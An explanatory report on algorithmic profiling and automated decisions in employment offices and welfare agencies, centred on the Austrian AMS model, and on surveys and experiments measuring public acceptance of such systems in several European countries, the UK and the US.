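# Public attitudes toward automated decisions in employment and welfare services, and the belief that they are inevitable

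## What are these systems, and who is subject to them?

Employment offices and welfare agencies in many countries use software to help make decisions about the people who turn to them. Some programs suggest which job seekers should get a training place. Others calculate benefit payments or pick out claims for an investigator to review. These are all called automated decision systems, meaning software that uses fixed rules or statistical prediction to make a decision about a person or recommend one to an official. The term covers both a program that stops a payment before anyone has opened the file and one that shows an adviser a percentage, which the adviser is free to ignore. A survey respondent who hears the phrase "algorithms in the welfare office" could have any of these quite different systems in mind.

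In job-seeker profiling, an employment office estimates a person's chance of finding work and uses the estimate to decide what help to offer. The estimate is based mostly on administrative data, such as age, schooling, past jobs and earlier spells of unemployment, and in some countries also on answers to a questionnaire. The result is a probability, or a group label based on it, which an adviser uses when offering a course, a hiring subsidy, frequent appointments, or little help. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) notes that the details vary considerably between countries. Some offices predict the risk of long-term unemployment and others the chance of re-employment. Some give the most help to people at highest risk, while others look for the programme that would benefit each person most.

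In claims processing, the law already states who is entitled to what. The applicant supplies details of income, rent and household, and the agency often checks them against tax or social insurance records. The software applies the rules and returns a yes or no and an amount. An official may approve every result or see only the cases the software cannot settle, such as those with conflicting records. The worst error for the applicant is a false rejection, where someone entitled to a benefit is refused it. Software can answer much faster than an office with a backlog, which raises the question of how many extra wrong decisions people will tolerate for a faster answer (the speed-accuracy trade-off).

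Fraud risk scoring ranks benefit claims by their predicted likelihood of error or fraud. The software scores each claim using the claim itself, any other records the agency can link to it, and usually the results of past investigations, which it uses to identify what suspicious cases have in common. An investigator opens the files with the highest scores, asks for documents and may suspend payment. People with high scores are not automatically refused a benefit, but they have to prove their entitlement a second time. Achterhold and colleagues cite the prediction of welfare fraud in the Netherlands as an example of profiling used to target punishment, whereas employment offices use it to target help.

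### The Austrian profiling model, step by step

The Austrian case best shows how these systems work, because the developers published part of their formula and outside researchers then analysed it. In October 2018 the Public Employment Service Austria (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) announced plans for a profiling system that Synthesis Forschung, a Viennese research firm, had developed for it. The system was officially named AMAS but is better known as the "AMS algorithm". It ran in a trial, but the data protection authority banned it in 2020 and it never reached full national use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the project had already ended by the time a court annulled the ban. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reconstructs the model from the developers' papers and the AMS's answers to official inquiries.

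The AMS used existing data, drawn from what job seekers had told it when they registered and from their social insurance records. The personal traits in the model were sex, age group (under 30, 30 to 49, 50 and over), citizenship (Austrian, other EU, non-EU), highest level of education, and whether the person had a health impairment. Care obligations counted only for women, which the head of the AMS defended by saying that they barely affected men's job prospects. The model also included occupation, classed as either production or services, and the state of the labour market around the person's local office, in five grades. The remaining variables described the previous four years: whether the person had worked at least 75% of the days, how often they had registered as unemployed, whether any spell had lasted longer than 180 days, and which AMS programmes they had already attended. The AMS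 left out motivation and social skills because it found them hard to measure. It also left out employers' hiring behaviour, although the law allowed it to collect such data.

The system used these variables to predict a person's short-term chance of work (at least 90 unsubsidised days within the next seven months) and long-term chance (at least 180 days within the next 24 months). It had 96 models, one for each combination of the two predictions, four kinds of employment record (complete, fragmented, "migration background" and young adult) and twelve points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month.

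Two cut-off points then turned the percentages into three groups, each with its own package of help.

| Group | Rule | Help planned |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | Short-term chance of 66% or more | Little support, on the assumption that these people find work anyway |
| B, middling chances | Everyone in neither A nor C | The full range of training and job subsidies, and the most contact with advisers |
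| C, low chances | Long-term chance of 25% or less | Cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

A few fixed rules overrode the calculation. Anyone with a promise of a job went into the high group, and people under 25 could not go into the low group. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, an evaluation from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. About 13% were in the high group, 59% in the middle and 28% in the low. These shares are approximate because the researchers had to shift both thresholds to bring their groups close to the original ones in size.

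The AMS concentrated money on the middle group because it believed that expensive programmes did little for people at either end. It also told staff in its guidance that sending low-chance clients to outside organisations would free time for the middle group. This was unusual, since most countries that profile job seekers do so to find those at risk early and help them more. The AMS's belief about programmes was also doubtful. Eppel and colleagues compared people who had received support with similar people who had not, and found that hiring subsidies and subsidised jobs helped the low group more than the middle one. Results for training courses were mixed, with no general disadvantage for the low group. They suspect that the AMS had looked at how many people were in work after a programme, which makes programmes seem more effective for people whose prospects were better to begin with.

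The adviser made the final decision. Researchers and lawyers use the term "human in the loop" for an official who reviews a system's output or makes the last decision. In its public leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), the labour ministry assured readers that the model only proposed a group and that programmes for women, older people and people with disabilities would continue. Training slides from the AMS (2020) described the score as a "second opinion" but also listed exceptions in which a fixed rule or a further check took precedence over the adviser. It is hard to know how much the adviser's freedom would have mattered in daily work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* points to a similar system in Poland, where counsellors hardly ever changed the category that the software suggested. Austrian advisers were also supposed to explain the score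 to each client and give reasons for overruling it, which takes time, although the system was meant to save time.

### How a trait lowers a score

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the developers' documentation, includes one of the model's formulas. It calculates the short-term chance of employment, at the start of a spell, for people with a complete four-year record. Each trait has a positive or negative number. The numbers that apply to a person add up to a sum *s*, and the person's chance of employment is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which always falls between 0 and 1.

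The baseline is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who worked in services for most of the past four years, never registered as unemployed in that time, has no health impairment and lives in a good labour market. His sum is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, so an otherwise identical woman has a sum of −0.04 and a chance of 49%. Being 50 or over subtracts 0.70, so an otherwise identical man of that age has a sum of −0.60 and a chance of 35%.

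The effect of a lower score depended on which threshold a person was near. Suppose the young man had registered as unemployed in one of the past four years, for less than six months. This adds 0.65 to his score, since people who were registered only briefly before tend to leave quickly again. His chance is now 68%, which puts him in group A, with little support. The matching woman has a 65% chance, which puts her in the well-funded group B. Near the upper threshold, then, the deduction for being a woman brought more help. Near the lower one, it would have pushed women out of group B and into group C. Public criticism understandably focused on this deduction, which does not by itself show who was worse off.

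The formula simplifies the system. Eppel and colleagues explain that the working version sorted past clients into small groups by their exact combination of traits and gave each new client the success rate of the matching group. If 25 out of 50 similar people had found enough work, the system gave the new client a 50% chance. Some 49,000 of the 81,000 possible combinations contained nobody, so the developers merged groups that were too small by dropping traits until each had at least ten cases.

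The AMS defended the use of sex and age by saying that the model recorded the "harsh reality" of the labour market and did not create it. Allhutter and colleagues reply that a record of past discrimination is no longer neutral once an office uses it to ration help, because people in a disadvantaged group then get less support and find less work, and their results enter the next round of data. They also object that job seekers could change few of the traits that counted against them. Both sides can be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether an employment office should allocate help according to a forecast or try to prevent the outcome it predicts.

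For the selected populations that the developers reported on, between 80% and 91% of the people placed in group A or C turned out as predicted. The published model for young adults did much worse when Achterhold and colleagues applied it to 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, putting about a third of them in the wrong group. Being female raises the score in that version, and the model wrongly assigned women to the high group more often than it did men, which would have denied those women support they needed. The test covers one city and one age range, and the researchers had only the simplified formula, so it cannot establish how the full system would have performed.

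### Who is affected, and who is asked

Holl and colleagues put the number of AMS cases at about 1.2 million a year, where a case is one spell on the register and some people have several. Austria has around nine million inhabitants, so even a system meant for every registered job seeker would have left most of them unaffected in any given year. Other systems reach fewer people still. A program that checks housing benefit claims, for example, does not affect a homeowner with a steady job. An unaffected citizen is someone who is not subject to the system in question and does not expect to be. A non-claimant is someone who currently receives no welfare benefit. The two groups differ because someone who lost a job last week may have claimed nothing yet and still be about to get a score, while a claimant may receive a benefit that is handled without software.

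The opinions of unaffected citizens also matter. They elect the governments that give agencies their budgets and legal powers. They pay most of the taxes that fund the benefits, so they have an interest both in stopping fraud and in not paying for software that fails. They also make up most of the respondents in most surveys, so the overall result can hide the views of the people whom the system sorts. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults, 50 are registered as unemployed. If 80% of the others find profiling acceptable but only 40% of the unemployed do, the overall figure is 78%, two points lower than it would be without the unemployed respondents. The researchers also cannot say much about those 50 on their own, because the margin of error for a group that small is about 14 percentage points either way.

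The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. In research on this subject, acceptance means only that someone does not oppose a system's use, and people can have quite different reasons for not opposing it. For example, three people might all tell an interviewer that profiling at the employment office is acceptable. The first approves of it, meaning that she judges it good or fair, because she thinks a statistical forecast is fairer than an adviser's hunch. The second is indifferent, having worked for the same firm for twenty years and never thought about profiling. The third is resigned. He is out of work and dislikes the idea, but he sees no point in objecting because he assumes the office will introduce profiling whatever he says.

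They would all give the same answer to a single question, yet they would react to different news. The woman who approves might change her mind if she saw proof that the forecasts are often wrong. The neighbour might form an opinion if he lost his job. The brother already thinks the system is bad, but he would need a reason to believe that someone could stop it. To tell these people apart, a survey has to ask at least whether they think the system is good and whether they think it will come regardless of what citizens want.

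Researchers often go beyond direct questions by using vignettes or conjoint experiments. A vignette is a short invented case that respondents read and judge, such as a 52-year-old warehouse worker whom a computer places in the low-chance group and who therefore gets no training course. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether an adviser confirmed the result, show each version to a different random set of people and compare the answers. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two or more options whose features all vary at random, such as profiling systems that differ in the data they use, their error rate and who makes the final decision. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's preferences. Conjoint experiments give good information about which system people prefer, but someone who would reject every system still has to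 pick one unless the designers include the option of having none.

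## What do people say when surveys ask about them?

Most people who answer survey questions about automated decision systems did not know beforehand that public bodies used them. The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg surveys a random sample of Sweden's residents every year. In autumn 2024 it asked whether they knew that computers make some decisions in the public sector, and only 23% said yes (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025, *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*). Denk, Hedström and Karlsson (2022) used earlier rounds of the same survey and also found that only a minority knew.

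Awareness is low for a country where almost 90% of people use the internet daily. The Swedish Tax Agency has automated more and more of its decisions, and every adult has to file a return, so many of the 77% who said no have probably received an automated decision. Actual awareness may be even lower, because the question suggests the answer and some people do not like to admit that they did not know.

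In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey run with The Alan Turing Institute, 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess whether someone is entitled to benefits such as Universal Credit, the main payment for working-age households on low incomes. 93% had heard of driverless cars. Awareness of benefit assessment had barely changed since the previous round two years earlier.

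*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) uses "awareness" in a different sense. Its "awareness index" combines three statements about people's rights over the data that automated systems use, each of which respondents marked from 1 (not aware) to 3 (very aware). People in all three countries studied generally did not know these rights, according to Södertörn University, where Kaun works. Someone can know data protection law well without knowing that the local employment office calculates scores, so the index cannot be compared with the Swedish and British figures.

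Having heard of a system and knowing one's data rights are also linked to different opinions. British respondents who had heard of AI in benefit assessment were more likely to think that its benefits outweighed their concerns. In the survey by Kaun and colleagues, people who knew more about their data rights were no more positive about job-seeker profiling than others, and in Germany and Estonia they were more negative about automation in child welfare. These results don't show whether an information campaign would make people more positive, since people who already like technology may read more about it.

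Most respondents, then, first hear of the system from the survey question. They are giving first impressions of the description, and small differences in it can greatly affect their answers.

### Sorting job seekers in Estonia, Germany and Sweden

Few surveys describe job-seeker profiling to ordinary citizens. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found 99 about AI in general but only 21 about public administration. This scarcity makes the survey by Kaun and colleagues useful. The market research company Kantar Sifo collected the answers between 18 October and 9 November 2021 from people aged 18 to 75: 1,500 in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. Between 15% and 17% of those invited took part, which is normal for an online panel but could bias the results. If people comfortable with technology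 were more likely to respond, the results would look somewhat too favourable.

Each respondent read three vignettes. In the first, an employment office plans to automate its assessment of how likely unemployed people are to be hired. Job seekers answer a 20-item questionnaire, and their scores place them in groups that receive different training and support. In the second, a system estimates the risk that a child will be harmed at home, using the family's history of abuse and drug problems, the parents' education and income, and the neighbourhood's crime rate. A high score automatically triggers a home visit by social workers. In the third, police use facial recognition to stop and search anyone who matches a database, although the system often picks out the wrong person. The researchers made up the error rates and did not say which country the stories were set in.

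After each vignette, respondents rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 4 (completely agree). For the employment office, the statements were about whether the system would be efficient, objective and just. Each person's score for a vignette is the average of their three ratings.

| Average score (1 to 4) | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
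| Risk scores in child welfare | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The midpoint of this scale is 2.5, and respondents had no neutral option. A person who mildly disagreed with two statements and mildly agreed with the third would score 2.33, close to the Swedish average for job-seeker sorting. All three countries averaged below the midpoint for this vignette, Germany only just, and above it for the other two. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, was between 0.60 and 0.67 for job-seeker sorting, so every country had plenty of people on both sides of the midpoint.

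The differences between the countries were statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain them, but they were small. The widest gap on job-seeker sorting, between Germany and Estonia, was 0.20, or a little over half a point on one of the three statements. Kaun and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.03 for this vignette and 0.01 for the other two, so a respondent's country accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in opinions on job-seeker sorting and 1% in the other two cases.

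The differences between the vignettes were larger. Swedes rated child-welfare scoring 0.55 higher than job-seeker sorting, Estonians 0.58 higher and Germans 0.32 higher. Some of this may be because the statements differed between vignettes, but job-seeker sorting came last in all three countries. This is surprising, since the other two systems can lead to social workers visiting a family or an innocent person being searched. Perhaps people accept more intrusion when they can picture a child or crime victim the system might protect, but this is only a guess, because the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

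Kaun and colleagues' own explanation is based on the different welfare states. They suggest that Germans associate automation with surveillance and so prefer it in a milder setting such as the employment office. The study's averages do not fit this well, because although Germans were more positive about sorting job seekers than Swedes and Estonians were, they still liked it less than either of the more intrusive systems.

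The researchers also ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each characteristic is related to the score when the others are held constant. Older people were more positive about job-seeker sorting in all three countries, and people with more education were more sceptical. Gender made no difference. Many of the older respondents would have been retired or close to it, and had little reason to imagine themselves in an employment office. For facial recognition, by contrast, older people were more negative in Estonia and Sweden, and better-educated people were more positive in Germany and Sweden. The researchers similarly speculate that, in the police vignette, highly educated people may not expect the police to stop them.

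Unexpectedly, people in Germany and Estonia who had more trust in the government, parliament, police and courts were less positive about job-seeker sorting. The association was also negative in Sweden, but not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people who trust officials want them to keep deciding, while those who distrust them would rather have a computer decide. The result could also come from the statistical method, because the regression controls for people's general enthusiasm for automation. If trust increases that enthusiasm, the estimate leaves out that part of its influence, and what remains could be negative even if trusting people are not more sceptical overall.

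The characteristics in the regression account for 14% of the variation in opinions on job-seeker sorting in Germany, 23% in Sweden and 28% in Estonia, which leaves most of the difference between supporters and opponents unexplained.

### Why a general question gives a different answer

An earlier article by the same three researchers, based on the same survey, seems to contradict these results. Södertörn University summarized it as finding that Estonians and Swedes were more positive about automation than Germans. Yet Germans were the most positive of the three about sorting job seekers.

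The two articles rest on different questions. For the earlier one, the researchers introduced a general measure, the "suitability index", in which respondents judge whether automated decision-making would be suitable in six settings, including state administration, municipal administration, school supervision and health care. The questions don't describe any particular system, so respondents have to think of an example themselves. An Estonian may well think of the country's online public services, which Kaun and colleagues describe as a significant part of Estonia's national identity. The vignette provides an example involving a questionnaire, a score and unequal help. Someone can be proud of filing taxes online and still dislike the idea of a score deciding who gets a training course.

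Within each country, people who found automation more suitable in general were also more positive about job-seeker sorting. But a pattern among individuals in one country need not hold between countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that Estonians score half a point higher than Germans on the general index, and that each point on that index goes with an extra 0.3 on the job-seeker vignette. General attitudes alone would then put Estonia 0.15 ahead of Germany. Estonia was actually 0.20 behind, so something about this system, or about what Estonians expect of an employment office, must have more than cancelled the advantage.

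Estonians were enthusiastic about digital government, but of the three countries, support for job-seeker profiling was lowest in Estonia. A government would therefore be mistaken to treat survey support for digital government as a mandate for profiling.

Vignettes have the opposite weakness, because their results apply only to the system they describe. Respondents judged a system that used a questionnaire, so their answers don't show what they would think of one like the Austrian AMS model, which relied on existing records. Since everyone read the same text, we can't tell which detail put people off.

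### Tax returns and income support in Sweden

The Swedish SOM survey lets us compare different decisions within one country. The institute drew a random sample of 3,750 residents aged 16 to 90 and received 1,801 replies between September and December 2024. The response rate was 50%, about three times as high as in the three-country survey. Sundberg and colleagues asked about decisions on tax returns, citizenship applications and income support, the last-resort payment that municipalities make to people who cannot support themselves. People apply for this payment every month. The law requires caseworkers to judge each case individually, but many municipalities now use software that looks up applicants' income in other government registers.

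Respondents said how far they agreed that it was appropriate for computers to make each kind of decision, and what they thought would happen if computers replaced civil servants. The table gives the share who agreed completely or to some extent.

| When computers decide | Tax return | Citizenship | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate | 77% | 25% | 29% |
| Decisions are more legally secure | 72% | 36% | 46% |
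| Decisions are more impartial | 79% | 65% | 67% |
| People's situations get less consideration | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Decisions are less transparent | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| The individual has more work | 41% | 47% | 47% |

Swedes were almost three times as likely to accept computer decisions on tax as on income support. The reasons people usually give against automation do not explain this gap. For both kinds of decision, three-quarters of respondents thought that computers would take less account of people's situations, and about seven in ten expected less transparency. These drawbacks seem to have mattered less to them for tax, perhaps because a tax return is mostly arithmetic based on figures that employers have already sent in, while an application for income support is largely an account of someone's situation.

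Impartiality does not explain the gap either. Two-thirds of respondents expected computers to be more impartial about income support, yet most of them must still have found automated decisions there inappropriate. The clearest difference is in legal security, which means roughly whether people can rely on getting the decision the law entitles them to. For tax, 72% expected legal security to improve, compared with only 46% for income support.

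Sundberg and colleagues offer two other possible reasons. Swedes trust their Tax Agency, and nearly all of them have dealt with it, while few have ever applied for income support or citizenship. The researchers cannot tell whether people answered from experience or from a general idea of how society works. On income support, most respondents must have been judging decisions about other people.

The survey also included the same statements about computer decisions in general. Only 38% expected more legally secure decisions, close to the 36% for citizenship and far below the 72% for tax. People asked about computers making decisions for the state apparently do not think first of tax, the automated decision they are most likely to have received. The SOM questions used the word "computers" because the institute keeps its wording the same from year to year, and Sundberg and colleagues acknowledge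 that "AI" might have produced somewhat different answers.

### Welfare eligibility in the United Kingdom

The newest British survey that covers benefits used the term AI. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 adults answered questions about eight uses of AI, including assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. They belonged to a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% of the panel members invited took part. Most answered online, but 222 answered by phone because they had no internet access or preferred the phone. The researchers included extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the population.

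For welfare eligibility, 47% thought AI would be beneficial and 59% were concerned about it, so at least 6% held both views. Only driverless cars (75%) and mental health chatbots (63%) concerned more people. For facial recognition by police, 39% were concerned and 91% considered it beneficial.

Respondents could then choose specific benefits and concerns from a list. Just over half (52%) expected AI to be faster than welfare officers, 43% thought it would save money, and only 23% thought it would be more accurate. The most common concerns, at 60% each, were that officers would rely too heavily on the technology and that it would be less able to consider individual circumstances. Respondents also worried that it would be hard to understand how decisions were reached (54%) or who was responsible for a mistake (52%).

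Discrimination came near the bottom of the list of concerns. Only 14% feared that AI would discriminate more than welfare officers do, and 39% thought it would discriminate less. This is consistent with Swedes' belief that computers are impartial. In Austria, however, the deduction for women was central to public criticism of the AMS model. British respondents had seen no formula, and most of them had only just learned that such systems existed. People who vaguely believe that machines are neutral might change their minds after seeing a published coefficient like the Austrian one.

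Opinions also differed by income and ethnicity. For most of the eight uses, people on low incomes had a less favourable balance of benefits and concerns than people on higher incomes, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, digital skills and other characteristics. Not everyone on a low income claims benefits, but the income difference fits the surveys described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), in which benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people. Of Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% of the public.

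Laws and regulation would make 72% of respondents more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous round, and 65% wanted procedures for appealing against its decisions. When choosing between accuracy and explanation, 62% wanted an explanation with every decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* (2025) also found that people in the UK were uncomfortable with AI assessing benefits without human oversight.

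None of these questions distinguishes people who approve of automated decisions from people who are resigned to them. The Swedish question about whether automation is appropriate comes closest to measuring approval, while the British questions measure hopes and worries.

Public support also seems to depend on what the software is for. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2025 what role AI should play in various tasks, 70% said it should play at least a small one in searching for fraud in government benefits claims. The gap between this and the Swedish 29% for computer decisions on income support may exaggerate the difference in support, because "at least a small role" would include a program that only flags files for an investigator. The question also mentions catching fraud but not the honest claimants who may have to prove their entitlement again.

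The Department for Work and Pensions (2026), the British benefits ministry, published a survey of 5,001 people from October and November 2025. 70% put accurate payment first, even if the department had to ask for more personal data, and 14% preferred to limit the data, even if some payments were wrong. The question did not mention software, but automated checks need such data, so a minister could easily quote the 70% in support of them. The British public's concern about AI in welfare suggests that many of the same people would object to how the department might use the data.

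### Has opinion changed since?

Of these surveys, only the British one tracks opinion on welfare automation over several years, and it shows a marked rise in concern. In the first round, conducted in November 2022 and reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 44% were concerned about the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility. Two years later the figure was 59%, while the share who saw benefits stayed about the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the second sample included Northern Ireland and the first did not, but this cannot explain much of the rise, since only 4% of second-round respondents lived there. Concern also rose for every other use that both rounds covered, which suggests a change in attitudes to AI as a whole more than a reaction to events in the benefits system.

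ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between most of the early surveys and the later ones. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two Swiss surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from early 2022 and one from summer 2023. Across seven kinds of decision, the share of answers that called a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. The scenarios include loans, hiring and the release of prisoners, but not benefits or employment services.

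American surveys found a similar change around the same time. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports from Pew's data that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in each year from 2023 to 2025, up from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose 11 points between 2025 and 2026, to 47%. Gallup asked about businesses, jobs and tasks such as medical advice. In Britain, RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, concluded from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults that people were becoming more cautious about AI.

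The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same group of Americans twice, which makes it easier to tell real changes of mind from differences between samples. In all, 1,241 people answered both in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly moved, going from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. People's opinions on a specific AI issue can evidently change quickly while their general opinion of AI stays the same, so stable general opinion doesn't guarantee stable attitudes to welfare software.

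The same survey has one question on public services. In the first round, 24% expected AI to make government services more effective over the next ten years, and 31% expected it to make them less effective. Of the 13 areas that respondents judged, only medical research did better. People who used AI often were fairly optimistic (36% positive, 24% negative), while people who had not used it in the past month were much more pessimistic (12% positive, 40% negative). The centre did not repeat the question in the summer. The term "government services" could also mean anything from passport renewals to fraud investigations.

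## Which features of a system change people's judgement?

The surveys described so far gave every respondent the same description of each system. They can show that Swedes accept computer decisions on tax far more readily than on income support, but not which details of a system change people's minds. Experiments can identify those details by randomly varying the descriptions that respondents read.

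### Who makes the final decision

Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Humans versus machines* to find out how much it matters that a person makes the decision. In July 2021 they presented invented cases to the German Internet Panel, a standing group of people aged 16 to 75 recruited at random by survey researchers, who lent computers to some of those without one. Of the 4,108 members who took part, 3,930 gave usable fairness ratings. Each person read one case from each of four settings: a bank, an employer, the prison system and an employment agency.

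In every version of the employment agency case, the agency has developed a computer program for assigning support to job seekers. In the first version, a staff member compares the job seeker's data with those of people who have already taken part successfully, and then decides. In the second, the program makes the comparison and recommends a decision, but the staff member makes the final decision. In the third, the program compares and decides alone. The researchers also varied whether the program used information about the person from the internet, and whether the decision was about giving support or cutting financial assistance. After each case, respondents rated how fair and how acceptable they found this way of deciding on a four-point scale.

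Across the four settings, respondents found a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by the program alone. The program alone did worst in the employment agency, where it trailed the human decision by more than it did in the bank. In the bank, respondents preferred the recommendation to the mainly human decision, but this advantage was smaller at the employment agency. The agency and the bank got better ratings overall than hiring and early release from prison. Across all four settings combined, respondents chose the two lower answers ("not at all fair" and "a little fair") more often than the two higher ones.

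Florian Keusch, one of the researchers, explained in Kaul's article *Must Humans Have the Last Word?* (2022) that people object to algorithms working without human scrutiny, not to algorithms as such. The ratings show that people object to unscrutinised algorithms, but it is less certain that they have no objection to algorithms in general. Even the "human" version included a program that supplied the data, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have liked an employment office without software even more.

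Other details mattered less. Respondents rated a program that also searched the internet as less fair than one that used only past periods of work and unemployment. They rated decisions about support as somewhat fairer than decisions to cut benefits. The University of Mannheim's *Beurteilung des Einsatzes von automatisierten Entscheidungen in verschiedenen Lebensbereichen*, a short summary of the same experiment, seems to show the reverse, with slightly lower ratings for support. This is probably because the prison setting had no version with a punishment, so its low ratings pulled down the simple average only for support. The researchers' regression avoids this problem by controlling for the setting.

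Stable differences between respondents accounted for about half of the variation in ratings that the features of the cases did not explain. Some people rated almost everything as fair and others almost nothing. People who worried about their privacy gave the employment agency lower ratings. Women found full automation there more acceptable than men did. This is notable after the Austrian dispute over a formula that deducted points for being a woman, although these respondents had not read about any such deduction.

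Two newer experiments suggest that citizens may value safeguards such as human involvement less than the officials who design them expect. *Algorithmic governance* (2025), a Finnish study of child protection decisions, reports that both transparency about the algorithm and discretion for a human official made decisions seem more legitimate to 3,245 citizens and 842 top-level administrators, but that the effects were larger among the administrators.

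Using software can also lower people's opinion of the official. König and Arnesen (2025), in *How government uses of artificial intelligence*, gave 4,569 people in Norway a vignette about either a teacher who used AI to help assess students or a public servant who used it to divide money among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, and people who saw them this way found the decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for officials who deal directly with citizens. An employment adviser is more like the teacher than the public servant, so even if the adviser stays in charge, people may still approve less of decisions made with software.

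### Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal

The German vignettes left out how often the program was right, what it cost and whether a job seeker could appeal. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, varied all of these at once in a conjoint experiment. Between 19 and 23 December 2019, 2,143 members of a commercial online panel in the UK compared pairs of systems for processing permit applications and chose the system they preferred from each pair. Everyone saw five pairs for work visas and then five for parking permits. For half the sample, the parking policy left officials little discretion, and for the other half it left them a great deal.

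The effect of accuracy, for example, is the share of 99%-accurate systems that respondents chose minus the share of 80%-accurate systems they chose. The table shows these effects in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
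| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| £1,000 per application instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Cost and accuracy had the largest effects, followed by the right to appeal. Human involvement had one of the smallest. Its effect was clear only for visas, and the estimates for parking permits were weak enough that they might be due to chance. When officials had a great deal of discretion, respondents seemed to prefer a small human share (25%), though this estimate is also weak. They may not have trusted officials to use their discretion fairly.

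The table allows a rough estimate of whether the public thinks human review is worth the money. Suppose having officials make most of each visa decision raises the cost from £10 to £100 per application. If the effects simply add up, the system gains 4 points for the officials and loses 8 for the cost, so it becomes less popular. Horvath and colleagues also found little sign that human involvement made people more tolerant of a system that was inaccurate, opaque or without appeals. The main exception was an expensive parking permit under the policy with little discretion, which respondents minded less when officials made most of the decision.

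People who prefer to deal with an official in person or by phone did care how much of the decision humans made. Among them, the share who chose a visa system rose from 47% when the algorithm made the whole decision to 54% when officials made three-quarters of it. People who prefer to use an app were largely indifferent. Only 479 respondents passed all three of the survey's attention checks, so many of the others may have rushed through the tables. The results were much the same, though less precise, when the researchers left out the less attentive respondents.

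A right to appeal only helps people who would use it. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a survey experiment for the American research institute RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people in the US about decisions on employment and unemployment that had gone wrong, some made by a human and others by an algorithm. Respondents were slightly more likely to say they would turn to legal processes when the algorithm was to blame. Saying this is much easier than doing it, but the result suggests that people do not think they have to put up with a computer's mistake. Appeals may matter less in welfare than in permit decisions, since telling people about the right to appeal had no effect in the British part of the welfare surveys described by the Max Planck Society.

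### Do the German and British experiments contradict each other?

A German study and a British study both found that people tend to prefer more human involvement to less, at least for visas, but they differ on how important it is. In Germany, the presence of a human decision-maker made a clear difference to how fair people found a system, while in Britain it hardly mattered next to cost and accuracy. The studies' designs can explain much of this difference.

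The German respondents read that a program decided alone. They were not told how often it failed or what happened when it did, so they may well have seen the member of staff as the only protection against mistakes. British respondents were shown an error rate and an appeals procedure, which left less for a human to add. On this reading, Germans valued a human decision partly because they expected fewer mistakes and someone to complain to. Neither experiment tested this directly.

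The option with the least human involvement also differed. In the German version, the program determined the outcome automatically. In the British one, an administrator still processed the application, although the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so respondents could easily have imagined someone who would notice an obvious mistake. An official making 25% of a decision, as in the British version, is also harder to picture than an employee having the last word, as in the German one. Both differences would make the effect of human involvement smaller in the British results.

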